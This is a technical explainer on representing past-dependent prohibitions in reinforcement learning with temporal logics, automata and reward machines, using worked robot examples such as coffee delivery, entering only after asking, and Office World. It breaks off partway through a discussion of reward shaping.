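# Reward machines and automata for prohibitions that depend on the past

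## Prohibitions that depend on the past, and what a Markov decision process leaves out

Some prohibitions forbid an action because of something that happened earlier. These rules do not fit directly into a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that chooses step by step, because it scores each action by the present state alone. The usual remedy is to add a small memory in the form of a finite automaton, which runs alongside the process and tracks the events the rule depends on. A reward machine is such an automaton that also outputs a reward at each step. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, developed these tools largely for tasks with several stages, but the tools can also express prohibitions.

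In each of these three constructed examples, whether someone does wrong depends on an earlier event that the present scene does not show. Ana stays at home on Saturday evening, which is wrong if she told a friend on Thursday that she would come. A man rides off on his neighbour's bicycle, which is borrowing only if the neighbour agreed beforehand. A school suspends a pupil for breaking a window, which is unjust if the pupil has already served a suspension for the same window.

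Moral philosophers have long known that many duties depend on the past. Ross (1930) wrote in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* that a person who keeps a promise thinks "much more of the past than of the future". Ross sorts duties partly by what they rest on. Fidelity rests on the agent's own promises, reparation on the agent's own earlier wrongs, and gratitude on services that other people have done. Beneficence and the duty not to injure others need no earlier act, so only some duties require a memory. Ross also held that each of these duties can give way to a weightier one. He would, for example, miss a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident.

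### Deontological and agent-relative prohibitions

A prohibition is not deontological merely because it depends on the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes the familiar view that some choices are wrong however good their effects, even when one such choice would prevent several others of the same kind. On this view, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Each agent has to obey the norm, rather than maximise how often people obey it. One family of these theories centres on consent and forbids using another person's body, labour or talents without it.

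Such prohibitions are commonly agent-relative, meaning that they bind a particular agent and do not necessarily give anyone else a reason to help that agent comply. Under Philip Pettit's test, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it in full without a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it. His first example is a promise. Ana's reason to go out on Saturday is that *she* promised, and her flatmate, who promised nothing, does not share it.

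The encyclopedia calls this classification "close to being an orthodoxy" but notes a problem with it. Suppose Ana's reason were to keep the number of her own broken promises as low as possible. Then she ought to break one today if that saved her from breaking three next month, a trade that a deontologist rejects. To rule it out, her reason would have to be relative to the present moment as well as to her. The prohibition can also be stated without a pronoun. "That an act would be a violent assault is a reason not to do it" mentions no particular agent, yet it gives nobody a reason to reduce the total number of assaults. Designers therefore have to decide whether a machine should minimise its violations or treat the rule as a limit on what it may choose. To be useful to Ana, a memory also has to store who promised, not just that someone did.

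### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, has a set of states S and a set of actions A. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent receives a numerical reward r(s, a) for taking a in s, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks later rewards. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the best policy maximizes the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯.

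Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans and has two states, "battery high" and "battery low". If the robot searches when the battery is high, the battery stays high with probability α and drops to low with probability 1 − α. Each can earns a reward of 1, and a rescue after the battery runs flat gives a reward of −3. How the battery became low does not affect what happens next. This is the Markov property, which means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The chapter calls it "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state", because the state must contain whatever in the past still matters for the future.

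The property earns its keep in computation. The value V of following a policy π from state s satisfies

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

with the sum running over the next states s′. That is one equation per state, however many histories lead there. Learning methods exploit the same economy. Q-learning keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking a in s and choosing well afterwards. After every step it moves the entry part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the best entry for the new state.

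In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove pointed out that one can normally find a state description in which a robot's movements are Markovian. They said the difficulty comes from the rewards, because designers often want to reward behaviour that extends over time. Standard optimisation methods fail for such rewards because they rely on equations like the one above. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats reward in general as a function of the whole trajectory. A Markovian reward is then the special case in which any two trajectories with the same last transition earn the same reward at that point.

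Work on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning has often dealt only with prohibitions that depend on the current state. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed papers published before January 2024 and found that a common test was a grid with forbidden areas, where the agent's current square determines whether it has broken the rule. They found many of these examples hard to see as specifically ethical. They also count a paper as deontological if it codifies social norms and then optimises a utility function, which is a much looser use of the term than philosophers'.

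### Two ways to arrive at one door

A constructed example with four states shows the problem. A robot starts in a hallway. It can go to the owner's desk, where it asks to enter her room, or straight to the door of the room. From the desk it can go to the door. At the door it can wait or enter, and entering ends the run. Every move succeeds, and the owner always agrees. The rule is that the robot must never enter without having asked.

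The histories "hallway, door" and "hallway, desk, door" end in the same state. Entering is wrong after the first and fine after the second, but the reward r(door, enter) is the same number in both cases. With a reward of 5, all other rewards 0, and γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 at the start and the route by the desk is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, so the best policy enters without asking. With a reward of −5, the robot never enters, even when it has asked. Any other positive or negative value gives the same result as 5 or −5, respectively.

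A designer could instead reward the robot for visiting the desk, and in this toy world a bonus above 0.45 would be enough to send it there. But the bonus would not prohibit entering without asking, so a robot that was at the door and had not asked would still walk in and collect the reward of 5.

Adding a yes/no variable, "asked", to the state solves the problem. The four states become eight pairs, of which only six can occur (the robot is never at the desk without having asked, for instance). The reward for entering from the door can now be 5 if the robot has asked and −5 if it hasn't. Under the best policy, the robot stops at the desk on its way to the door, and if it reaches the door without having asked, it waits outside.

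The rule and the building have not changed. "History-dependent" therefore describes a rule together with a state description, not a rule alone. Adding the variable "consent given" to the bicycle case makes that rule Markovian too. Sometimes the variable is already part of the present scene, as when borrowers sign a form that hangs beside the bicycle. But the moral basis of the rule is still what happened in the past. If the form is forged, the process is in the "consent" state though nobody consented, and taking the bicycle is still wrong.

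Every rule becomes Markovian if the state is the entire history. However, an agent with four actions has over a trillion possible action sequences of twenty steps, so if it kept a table with a row for each history, it would almost never visit the same row twice and would learn nothing. The practical question is which variables to add to the state, and how many. Bacchus and colleagues warned that choosing them well by hand "requires considerable cleverness", particularly if the enlarged state space has to stay small. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) took up the same question in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, asking how to enrich the state as little as possible while making the rewards Markovian.

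### Labels, traces and a three-state automaton

The first simplification is to ignore everything except the events that rules mention. A labelling function maps what occurs in the process to names for these events. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) assigns a set of names to each state, while *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) assigns a set to each triple of state, action and next state. The second form suits prohibitions better because the next state may not show that a request was spoken. The sequence of labels from one run is its trace. With the labels *asks* and *enters*, the robot's long route produces the trace {asks}, {}, {enters}, and the short route produces {}, {enters}. The traces therefore distinguish the two routes, which the state "door" did not.

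Labels can also discard too much of the history. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* requires them to preserve enough of it to determine the reward, so a labelling function with no label for consent cannot support a rule about consent. Someone must also build the detectors, and a sensor that reports *consents* is harder to imagine than a door sensor that reports *enters*. *Reward Machines* (2020) acknowledges that its methods assume perfect detectors, which it calls unrealistic for many real problems.

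A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads the trace, and its state serves as memory. It consists of an alphabet Σ, here the possible sets of labels; a finite set Q of automaton states; a starting state q₀; a transition function δ, which gives the next automaton state for each current state and set of labels; and a set F of accepting states. The automaton accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends.

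For "never enter without having asked" three automaton states are enough: *not asked*, where it starts, *asked* and *violated*. The first two are accepting.

- In *not asked*, an empty label set changes nothing. The set {asks} leads to *asked*, and {enters} leads to *violated*.
- In *asked*, every label set leads back to *asked*.
- In *violated*, every label set leads back to *violated*, since no later courtesy undoes the entry.

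The remaining case is {asks, enters}, where the robot asks while crossing the threshold. The English sentence is ambiguous about whether this is allowed, but the automaton must have an arrow for it. Suppose the designer is lenient and points that arrow to *asked*.

There are infinitely many possible traces, but for this rule they fall into three groups, so it is enough to remember which group the current trace is in. Pairing each state of the MDP with the current automaton state gives the product process, an ordinary MDP in which the rule is Markovian. Adding the variable "asked" above did this by hand.

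### Writing the rule down in temporal logic

Rules can be specified more compactly in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) than by listing an automaton's transitions. For every LTLf formula, there is an automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true. LTLf has four main operators.

The operator □, read "always", means that a condition holds at every step from now on. For example, □¬strikes is the rule never to strike anyone, and striking someone at a single step breaks it.

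"Eventually", written ◇, requires something at some step, now or later. For example, ◇repays is a borrower's duty to pay the money back. A breach can be established only at the end of the trace, because until then the borrower might still pay. Ana's promise combines the two operators, □(promises → ◇keeps), and if it has no date attached, it too can be judged broken only at the end of the trace.

"Next", written ○, refers to the following step. For example, □(alarm → ○stops) requires a machine operator to stop at the step after any alarm. Brafman and colleagues define "next" to require that a following step exists, so a trace that ends on an alarm violates the rule. Under a weaker version of "next", an alarm at the last step does not violate it.

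"Until", written U, requires one thing to hold at every step before another occurs, and requires the second to occur eventually. The formula ¬enters U asks is therefore too strong for the robot's rule, because a robot that stays in the hallway all day without asking breaks it. The prohibition needs "weak until", written W, which is also true if the robot never asks and never enters. The formula ¬enters W asks matches the three-state automaton exactly, including in allowing the robot to ask on the threshold.

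Both versions let one request cover every later visit, but an owner may well want a new request each time. Brafman and colleagues give a pattern for this in an example where a physician must check a patient (a) before every update of the record (b): (¬b W a) ∧ □(b → ○(¬b W a)). With *asks* for a, *enters* for b, and the weaker "next" so that a run may end with an entry, the formula forbids a second entry on an old request. Every permitted entry now uses up its request, which changes three arrows in the automaton. From *asked*, both {enters} and {asks, enters} lead back to *not asked*. From *not asked*, {asks, enters} is still not a violation, but it leaves the automaton in *not asked*. "Never enter without having asked" can describe either rule, so whoever writes the formula has to find out which one the owner meant.

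## Coffee served only on request, compiled into an ordinary decision process

The standard example in this literature is a robot that fetches coffee. Bacchus and colleagues reward it for delivering a cup only if someone requested one earlier, perhaps within a set number of steps. Withholding the reward for an unrequested cup is weaker than prohibiting it, because the robot will still pour one if it gains anything else by doing so, such as a small bonus for emptying its flask.

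A constructed variant of the example adds the prohibition. The robot receives a reward of 5 for pouring a requested cup and a penalty of 5 for pouring an unrequested one, and each request covers one cup. The penalty gives the robot a reason not to pour without a request, but it doesn't rule out doing so, because a flask bonus above 5 would outweigh it.

### Rewards for whole histories

The formal model is a non-Markovian reward decision process, or NMRDP. It has the states, actions and Markovian transition probabilities of an MDP, but its reward function R assigns a number to every finite history. Bacchus and colleagues define a history as a sequence of states ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩. Brafman and colleagues use sequences of state–action pairs, which suit a rule about pouring because pouring is an action. At each step the agent receives R of the history so far, and the value of a policy is the expected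 discounted sum of these rewards, as in an MDP. The action a policy chooses can depend on the whole history.

Nobody can write such an R out as a table, since there are infinitely many histories. Both papers specify it with a finite list of pairs (φᵢ : rᵢ), each a temporal formula and a number. The reward at each step is the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history h at that point:

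R(h) = Σ { rᵢ : h satisfies φᵢ }.

### Saying "on request" in past temporal logic

Bacchus and colleagues wrote their formulas in a temporal logic that refers only to the past, because they held that an agent should earn rewards for what has happened. This kind of logic is now called pure-past linear temporal logic (PPLTL), and *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) builds it on two temporal operators. Yφ, read "yesterday" or "previously", is true if φ was true one step ago, and is always false at the first step. The formula φ S ψ, read "φ since ψ", is true if ψ was true at some step up to and including the current one and φ has been true at every step after that.

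With the labels *requests* and *serves*, define

pending = ¬serves S requests,

which means that someone has made a request and the robot has not served coffee since. The coffee robot then needs two pairs:

- serves ∧ Y pending : 5
- serves ∧ ¬Y pending : −5

Bacchus and colleagues give the formula in the positive pair to reward only the first delivery after a command. Negating its second half turns the formula into the ban.

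Both formulas are true only at the moment of pouring, so the robot receives one penalty for each unrequested cup. If the designer had instead attached the penalty to "the robot has at some point served an unrequested cup", the formula would stay true forever after the first offence. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 5 at every step from then on adds up to a discounted total of 50 at the time of the offence. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) deliberately treats safety rules in this second way. After a violation, its monitor outputs a fixed value, zero or negative, for the rest of the run, so a self-driving car that has run a red light cannot recover a positive return. The drawback is that further violations add no further penalty, so after one unrequested cup this rule would give the robot no reason to avoid serving more.

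### Labels that replace the history

To turn the NMRDP into an MDP, Bacchus and colleagues split each formula into a part about the present and a part about the previous step. For "since" the split is

φ S ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ)).

For the coffee robot, a request is pending now if someone makes one now, or if one was pending a step ago and the robot is not serving now. One bit, updated at every step, therefore replaces the whole history.

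The general operation, regression, takes a formula and the current state and gives the condition that must have held one step earlier for the formula to be true now. Regressing "serves ∧ Y pending" through a step on which the robot serves gives "pending". Any other step gives "false", because the formula requires the robot to serve on the current step.

The algorithm labels each state with the relevant subformulas that are true of the history. It first labels each state as it would be at the start of a run, when every subformula has a definite truth value. It then follows each possible transition, uses regression to find the next state's label, and adds the resulting state-label pair if it is new. The transition keeps its original probability. When no new pairs appear, the algorithm gives each pair the sum of the rewards whose formulas are true there.

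Bacchus and colleagues illustrate this with the reward formula Q ∧ YYP, which is true if Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. With P and Q as the only propositions, there are four ordinary states. Suppose each can follow any other. In the two states where Q is false, the formula is false regardless of P's history, so the label only has to record whether P was true one step ago, which can affect the reward at the next step. In the two states where Q is true, the label also has to record whether P was true two steps ago. There are therefore 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12 expanded states.

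### Building the product process

Brafman and colleagues reach the same kind of expanded MDP through automata. Take an MDP with transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a labelling function L(s, a), and an automaton with states Q, starting state q₀ and transition function δ. The product process keeps the actions and the discount factor and changes the rest:

1. Its states are the pairs (s, q), and a run that starts in s₀ now starts in (s₀, q₀).
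2. Taking action a in (s, q) leads to (s′, q′) with probability p(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s, a)), and with probability 0 otherwise.
3. The reward R′((s, q), a) is the sum of the rᵢ whose formulas are true of the history up to and including that step. A formula that stays true pays again at every step.

If there are several formulas, each can have its own automaton, and a product state is then a tuple (s, q₁, …, qₘ).

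In this version, the automaton reads the action and the label of the state the agent is leaving. In *LANTERN* (2026), a paper on transfer between reinforcement-learning tasks, the automaton instead reads the label of the next state. Its memory is then up to date when the agent arrives, but it never reads the label of the starting state, so a request made there is lost unless the designer chooses an initial automaton state that reflects it.

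### Two runs on a grid of twelve cells

In this constructed example, an office has four columns, A to D, and three rows, 1 to 3. The robot starts in A1 with a full flask. Reception is in B2, where someone always asks for a cup to be delivered to the meeting room in D1. The robot can move north, south, east or west, or pour. Any action in B2 has the label *requests*, pouring in D1 has the label *serves*, and everything else has an empty label. Pouring outside D1 has no effect.

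The automaton has two states, *none* and *pending*. A request moves it from *none* to *pending*, and serving moves it back. Otherwise, its state doesn't change. Pouring in D1 gives a reward of 5 in *pending* and −5 in *none*. With 12 cells and two automaton states, the product has 24 states.

| Step | Compliant run | Label | Reward | Violating run | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A1, none), north | {} | 0 | (A1, none), east | {} | 0 |
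| 2 | (A2, none), east | {} | 0 | (B1, none), east | {} | 0 |
| 3 | (B2, none), east | {requests} | 0 | (C1, none), east | {} | 0 |
| 4 | (C2, pending), east | {} | 0 | (D1, none), pour | {serves} | −5 |
| 5 | (D2, pending), south | {} | 0 | | | |
| 6 | (D1, pending), pour | {serves} | 5 | | | |

Both runs end with the same action in the same cell. Discounted to the start, the compliant run has a return of 0.9⁵ × 5, about 2.95, and the violating run has a return of 0.9³ × (−5), about −3.65. If every cup earned a reward of 5, the shorter route would be better. If the robot in the compliant run pours again at step 7, it does so from (D1, none) and receives a reward of −5, because it has already used up the request.

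Under the best policy for the product, the robot goes to reception in *none*, and in *pending* it goes to the meeting room and pours. It serves a cup at steps 6, 13, 20 and so on, for a total value of about 5.66. No policy that assigns a single action to each of the 12 cells can match this. If the action in D1 is to pour, the robot stays there and pours forever, and the total is about −23.6 even if the first cup was requested. Under the best such policy, the robot never pours, and the value is 0.

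Chance affects only the position. Suppose the floor is slippery and a move succeeds with probability 0.8. Going east from (B2, none) then leads to (C2, pending) with probability 0.8 and to (B2, pending) with probability 0.2. Both states are marked pending because somebody has made the request whether or not the move succeeds.

The count of 24 holds only if reception always has a customer. If requests arrived at random, the ordinary state would need a flag for "someone is asking right now", because the labelling function needs that information to detect a request. The base process would then have 24 states and the product 48. The automaton would still be necessary, because the flag doesn't record whether someone asked earlier.

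### Why solving the product is enough

Bacchus and colleagues defined what it takes for an expanded MDP to be equivalent to an NMRDP. There must be a map τ that strips the memory from an expanded state, so that τ(C2, pending) = C2, and a map σ that gives each ordinary state the memory of a run that is just beginning, so that σ(A1) = (A1, none). These maps have to meet three conditions:

- Adding an empty memory and then stripping it returns the original state: τ(σ(s)) = s.
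- If action a can lead from s to s′, then from every expanded version of s it leads to exactly one expanded version of s′, with the same probability.
- If a run of the NMRDP starts in s₀ and the matching run of the MDP starts in σ(s₀), the two earn the same reward at every step.

The third condition covers only runs that start with an empty memory, because the same actions can earn different rewards depending on the starting memory. Going from C2 to the meeting room and pouring earns 5 if the run begins in (C2, pending) and −5 if it begins in (C2, none). Only (C2, none) corresponds to a robot that starts the day in C2.

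The product process meets all three conditions. Dropping the automaton state from (s, q₀) leaves s. Because the automaton is deterministic, each ordinary transition has exactly one counterpart, which has the same probability by the definition of the product. After any history, the automaton is in the state it reaches by reading that history's trace, and this state, together with the current cell and action, determines which reward formulas are true.

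An optimal policy for the MDP then gives an optimal policy for the NMRDP, by the following steps.

1. *Histories match one to one.* Take a history of the NMRDP that starts in s₀. Its counterpart must start in σ(s₀), and the second condition fixes each later state in turn. Stripping the memory from the counterpart recovers the original.
2. *Policies carry over.* Let π′ be a policy for the MDP. Define π for the NMRDP by letting it choose, after each history, the action that π′ chooses in the last state of the matching history. Matching histories then involve the same actions and have the same probabilities.
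3. *Values agree.* Matching histories also earn the same rewards, by the third condition. The expected discounted sum of π from s₀ therefore equals that of π′ from σ(s₀).
4. *Nothing in the NMRDP does better.* Let π′ now be optimal, and let ρ be any rival policy for the NMRDP, however much of the past it uses. Copy ρ into the MDP by having it act on each history as ρ acts on the matching one. The copy has the same value as ρ. But in a finite MDP with discounting, no policy that looks at the history can beat the best policy that looks only at the current state. So the copy is worth at most as much as π′, and ρ is worth at most as much as π.

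Brafman and colleagues adopted this definition, and Adalat and Belardinelli still use it. Their proof covers the first three steps and leaves the fourth implicit, but without the fourth, a policy that makes cleverer use of history might still do better. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) uses the same kind of translation for temporal-logic tasks with constraints. In its example, a policy chooses one action in a certain state until the agent first visits another state, and a different action from then on. The extended model has two copies of the state where the choice changes, so a policy that depends only on the current state of that model can make the switch.

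The robot can follow the history-dependent policy without anyone writing it out. It runs the policy for the product and updates its automaton state after every step, which in the coffee office means remembering one bit. The theorem guarantees that this is optimal for the rewards as given, but whether the robot obeys the rule depends on the size of the penalty and on what other rewards it can get.

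### From past formulas to LTLf and LDLf

Brafman and colleagues switched to formulas about the future, like the LTLf formulas in the previous section, but their reward function evaluates them at every step as if the run ended there. Such a formula can give a reward more often than its author expects. For example, □(requests → ◇serves) is true whenever no request is outstanding, so attaching a reward to it also rewards a robot that nobody has asked for anything.

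A designer who wants to judge only complete runs can add an action *stop*, which makes a new proposition *done* true and after which no action is possible. Each formula φᵢ then becomes done ∧ φᵢ, and the robot collects its rewards once. If the only formula is a prohibition with a penalty, the robot can avoid the penalty forever by never choosing *stop*, so someone else has to end the run.

They also went beyond LTLf to LDLf, linear dynamic logic on finite traces, which adds regular expressions. In a regular expression, "a; b" means a followed by b, "a + b" means either one, and "a*" means any number of repetitions of a. The LDLf formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if some stretch of the trace, starting now, matches the pattern ρ and ends at a point where φ is true. For a robot that needs permission before it enters a restricted area, Brafman and colleagues give

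⟨((¬restr)*; perm; (¬restr)*; restr)*; (¬restr)*⟩end.

The pattern is a series of rounds in which the robot stays outside, receives permission, possibly stays outside longer, and then enters. After the last round it stays outside until the trace ends. Every entry uses up a permission. Since *restr* matches a single step, a robot that spends two steps inside needs a second permission, unless the label marks only the moment of entering. Brafman and colleagues remark that this formula is not easy to rewrite in LTLf. However, if permission and entry never fall on the same step, it is equivalent to the weak-until formula that required a new request for each entry.

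The gain in expressive power is clearer for rules that depend on whether a count is odd or even. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* that the past logic of 1996 covers only the "star-free" regular languages, those a pattern can describe with "then", "or" and "not" but without the star, the operator for repetition. It cannot express a reward given when p has been true at every step and the number of steps is even. LTLf has the same limit, but LDLf covers every regular language.

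In a constructed example of such a prohibition, the robot must not serve coffee while a do-not-disturb sign is on. A single button toggles the sign, and the robot's trace records only the presses, so serving is forbidden after an odd number of presses. A two-state automaton can track this, and LDLf can express it, but no formula of LTLf or of the past logic can.

Brafman and colleagues' construction is also modular. Each formula has its own automaton, so a designer who adds a rule adds one component to the state without changing the others. Adding a three-state automaton, such as the one for "never enter without having asked", would turn the 24 states of the coffee office into at most 72. The designer would then have to recompute the policy, because the old one may no longer be the best.

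Automata also help keep the expanded MDP small. Every DFA has a unique smallest equivalent, which a standard procedure can find. Brafman and colleagues prove that if each formula's automaton is minimal, so is the expanded MDP, provided that the original MDP has no duplicate states and the rewards of different formulas must be kept distinct. The 1996 method also aimed for a minimal MDP, but Thiébaux and colleagues found that it can fail to produce one when several formulas carry the same reward, because it distinguishes between pasts that lead to identical future rewards.

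Even the newer guarantee depends on how the automaton signals a reward. In Brafman and colleagues' construction, a formula gives its reward on every step that leaves its automaton in an accepting state. The automaton for "served on request just now" therefore needs a third state, which it enters right after the robot serves a requested cup, and the automaton for an unrequested cup needs a third state too. In the coffee office, the robot can then reach 26 product states instead of 24. The two extra states are versions of D1 in which the robot has just poured, and what follows from them is exactly what follows from (D1, none). They are unnecessary if the rewards are on the automaton's transitions, as in the worked grid and in reward machines. *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) merges all the formula automata into one machine with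 outputs, which sometimes saves exponentially many states.

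## An office delivery robot and its reward machine

A designer who knows every transition probability can compute the best policy for a product process directly. A robot that learns by reinforcement usually starts without that knowledge and has to learn by trial where its actions lead and what rewards they bring. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that learning the rewards by trial is mostly unnecessary, because rewards come from a program someone wrote, not from the environment, and the programmer can show that program to the learner. They write such a program as a reward machine.

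Reward machines were introduced with a task called Office World, which *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* still uses. A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid. It picks up coffee in cells marked c and mail in the cell marked m, and delivers them to the office, marked o. Some cells hold decorations, marked d here, which break when the robot steps on them. The first task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration.

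### The machine, transition by transition

The group's later journal paper, *Reward Machines* (2022), defines a simple reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. As before, U, u₀ and δᵤ are the states, starting state and transition function of a finite automaton. F is now a set of terminal states, which end the episode, instead of accepting states. The new function δᵣ gives a single number as the reward for each combination of a state in U and a set of labels.

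For the coffee task, U contains the initial state *empty* and *coffee*. The terminal states are *failed* and *delivered*, and the machine has six transitions in total.

| State | Labels at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *empty* | d | *failed* | 0 |
| *empty* | c but not d | *coffee* | 0 |
| *empty* | neither c nor d | *empty* | 0 |
| *coffee* | d | *failed* | 0 |
| *coffee* | o but not d | *delivered* | 1 |
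| *coffee* | neither o nor d | *coffee* | 0 |

The 2018 version differs in that, from *coffee*, it gives a reward of 1 for reaching the office even if the robot breaks a decoration in the same cell. The two versions agree in Office World because each marked cell has only one mark, but they would differ on a map where the office and a decoration share a cell.

The robot earns a reward of 1 for entering the office only if it has already fetched coffee, so the reward depends on the past. The rule about decorations is simpler, because stepping on one breaks the rule regardless of what happened before. This rule is also weakly enforced, because breaking a decoration earns 0, the same as standing still. A robot with no route to the coffee would therefore have no reason to avoid the decorations.

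A general reward machine outputs a function of the state, action and next state instead of a number. It can therefore penalize a robot for the force it applies at each step, regardless of which events occur.

### Adding a ban on entering without the mail

Suppose we extend the example so that the robot must not enter the office before it has collected the mail. The machine now has to track two things, so it needs two more states, *mail* and *both*. Each entry in the table below gives the next state and the reward. An unmarked floor cell leaves the state unchanged and earns 0.

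| State | c | m | o | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *empty* | *coffee*, 0 | *mail*, 0 | *failed*, −1 | *failed*, 0 |
| *coffee* | *coffee*, 0 | *both*, 0 | *failed*, −1 | *failed*, 0 |
| *mail* | *both*, 0 | *mail*, 0 | *mail*, 0 | *failed*, 0 |
| *both* | *both*, 0 | *both*, 0 | *delivered*, 1 | *failed*, 0 |

If the robot has only coffee, entering the office is now a violation, although that step used to complete the task. The robot may enter and leave the office with only mail, but then it has no coffee to deliver.

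Toro Icarte and colleagues have a similar task, "deliver a coffee and the mail", whose machine also tracks both items but allows an early visit to the office. If the shortest way to the mail leads through the office, the robot may take it under their task but not under the ban.

The −1 for forbidden entry matters when the robot cannot reach the mail, perhaps because a door is locked. If the reward were 0 instead, the robot would lose nothing by going in.

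In the 2018 paper's simple machines, and in *RM-VLM* (2026), the reward depends on the machine states before and after the step, not on the labels. Going from *empty* to *failed* therefore earns the same reward whether the robot entered the office or broke a vase. A designer who wants −1 for one and 0 for the other needs two failure states.

### One format for several languages

The designer doesn't have to draw the table by hand. According to *Reward Machines*, Camacho and colleagues argued in 2019 that designers can specify rewards in many languages and have software translate them into reward machines. The ban is the formula ¬o W m, where W is the "weak until" from the first section. A three-state automaton recognises this formula, with the states *no mail*, *mail* and *violated*. The designer assigns a reward of −1 to the arrow into *violated* and runs this automaton alongside the four-state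 coffee machine.

That gives twelve pairs of states. Every pair in which either part has failed can merge into a single *failed* state. The pair "delivered, no mail" cannot occur, because entering the office without the mail is a violation. This leaves the six states of the ban machine.

LTLf, LDLf and pure-past formulas can all be converted into reward machines, so a learning method written for reward machines works for each of them. Reward machines have the same limits as finite automata, so they cannot enforce a ban on taking out more than was put in if the amounts have no upper bound. *RM-VLM* builds reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, and *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines reward machines with a logic for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed. If nobody can state the rule, an agent may be able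 to learn the machine, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses this problem for noisy rewards.

### Learning from moves the robot did not make

The simplest way to train the robot is to run ordinary Q-learning on the product process. The table has an entry Q(s, u, a) for each cell s, machine state u and action a, and each step updates one entry. *Reward Machines* uses this as its baseline. This method works but wastes information. If the robot reaches the office without coffee, it learns that the office is a poor place to look for coffee, but not that the same step would have completed the delivery if it had been carrying coffee.

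A learner that has the machine can work this out. The floor plan does not depend on what the robot is carrying, so the move from s to s′ would have been the same in every machine state, and the machine gives the reward for each state. The 2018 paper built an algorithm called Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) on this idea. The later paper's version is called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). Each step goes as follows.

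1. In cell s and machine state u, the robot chooses an action a, usually the one with the highest entry and occasionally a random one. It arrives in s′.
2. The labelling function reports the events of that move.
3. For every non-terminal machine state ū, and not only the actual one, the algorithm looks up the next state ū′ and the reward r̄.
4. It moves Q(s, ū, a) a fraction α of the way towards r̄ + γ max Q(s′, ū′, a′), with the maximum over actions a′. If ū′ is terminal, the target is r̄ alone.
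5. The robot carries on from s′ in the machine state it has actually reached.

The robot with the mail ban steps from the corridor into the office, carrying only the mail. With the settings from the 2022 grid experiments (α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and every entry starting at 2), this one move has four effects.

| Machine state | Reward | Next state | Target | New value of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
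| *empty* (imagined) | −1 | *failed* | −1 | 0.5 |
| *coffee* (imagined) | −1 | *failed* | −1 | 0.5 |
| *mail* (actual) | 0 | *mail* | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 1.9 |
| *both* (imagined) | 1 | *delivered* | 1 | 1.5 |

Ordinary Q-learning would have changed only the third row. The changes to the first two rows are useful for a prohibition because the robot has lowered its estimate of the value of forbidden entry by making a permitted one. The robot can still violate the ban while it learns, since the random actions in step 1 can take it through the door.

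Tabular CRM converges to an optimal policy if the robot keeps trying every action in every state. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies because each imagined experience has the same probability it would have in reality, p(s′ | s, a), which does not depend on the machine state. This requires s to include any effect a violation has on the environment. For example, if a forbidden entry sets off an alarm that locks the doors, s has to include whether the doors are locked. Otherwise, the robot will learn from imagined moves that could not have happened.

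QRM keeps a separate table for each machine state, while CRM keeps one table with the machine state as an extra index, but their updates are identical. QRM can also share experience between tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a robot with three tasks, whose machines have 4, 4 and 5 states. Every step updates all 13 tables, so a robot that passes the office on patrol gets better at deliveries. The methods diverge when neural networks replace the tables, because QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as input.

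CRM makes labelling errors more damaging because one misread event corrupts the entries for several machine states at once. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) proposes machines that need no separate labelling function.

### Reward shaping, and why it leaves the best policy alone

In the coffee task the robot gets no reward until it delivers, so at first it has nothing to guide it. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards. Poorly chosen ones can change which policy is best, but Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind cannot. This kind assigns each state x a number Φ(x), called its potential, and adds γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) to the reward for going from x to x′.

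The reason is that the additions cancel. Over a run x₀, x₁, x₂, … their discounted sum is

(γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)) + γ(γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)) + γ²(γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)) + ⋯

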